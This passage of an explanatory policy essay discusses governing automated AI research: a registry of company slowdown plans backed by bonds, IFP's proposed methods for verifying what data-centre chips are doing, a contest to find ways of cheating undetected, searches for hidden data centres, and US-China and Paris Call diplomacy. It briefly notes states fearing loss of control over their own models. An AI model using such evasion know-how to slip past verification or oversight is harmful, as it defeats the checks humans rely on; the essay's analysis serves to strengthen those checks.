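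For example, the registry could include a scenario in which AI doubles the pace of research at two companies at once. If each company planned to slow down only after the other did, the authority would discover the deadlock before the crisis. This would be valuable because the companies' safety frameworks already contain such conditions. The authority could also discover that three companies all expected the same small government office to test their models in the same week.

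The registry would be cheap, and companies would not have to agree on how likely the danger is. But Mengesha relies mainly on openness rather than legal commitment, and a company could file a plan too vague to test. The proposal partly addresses this with rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing power or government contracts, and with bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Someone would still have to rule that the trigger had been met, so bonds depend on the same independent measurements as a legal limit. A company could also protect its bond by choosing a trigger that is unlikely to be met soon.

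The registry would be most useful within a single country, where the authority could require plans from everyone. Foreign companies would have little reason to reveal theirs, and a rival could use a detailed plan to predict when a company would slow down. Mengesha suggests that the plans might be visible only to the authority and the relevant actors, but those actors would include a company's domestic rivals.

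### Checking what the chips are doing

An agreement between countries needs some way to detect cheating. IFP describes four possible methods:

- Meters in data centres could record limited information, such as power use, to infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips could confirm particular facts about that work.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computations to see whether the results match what the operator reported.
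- A trusted AI system could examine confidential records, report only whether the operator had kept the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

None of these methods is ready. According to IFP, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for catching others who break them. This is a good way to find weaknesses, because a real participant would have far more money and a stronger motive to cheat, and could probably exploit any weakness the teams found.

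Even mature verification methods would suit some limits better than others. A large training run may leave a recognisable pattern of power use. But an AI agent that writes research code uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer, so the two would be hard to tell apart with a power meter. Countries could therefore check a cap on training compute more easily than a rule about which decisions people must make, and the stages most informative about human control are likely to be the hardest to verify from outside.

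Inspectors also can't check a data centre they don't know about. IFP wants intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones using satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar methods for some arms agreements. But a data centre is easier to disguise than a missile silo, because ordinary businesses use data centres too.

### Talks between governments

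IFP wanted the US government to use its September 2026 AI risk dialogue with China to start work on joint guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. There is a small precedent, because companies from both countries signed the same safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The two governments have not publicly agreed on any limit for automated AI research since then.

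China might agree to a limit if it feared losing control of its own models, or if it expected the United States to pull further ahead without one, but it might refuse if it saw the limit as a way to preserve the American lead. A trigger based on model capability would affect the leading country first and let the other catch up, while a cap on computing power could freeze the American advantage. Negotiators would therefore have to consider how each kind of limit affects the race as well as how much it reduces the danger.

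Smaller groups of countries can act sooner. Rasser suggests that allies recognise each other's security reviews, so that companies don't have to repeat them in every country. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

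The Paris Call cannot restrain a race whose most important participants have not signed it. The shared alerts could still help companies respond sooner, because a company that learns of a rival's accident within days can check its own systems for the same fault. To turn the alerts into a trigger, the signatories would have to agree on which incidents require a halt and how long it should last.
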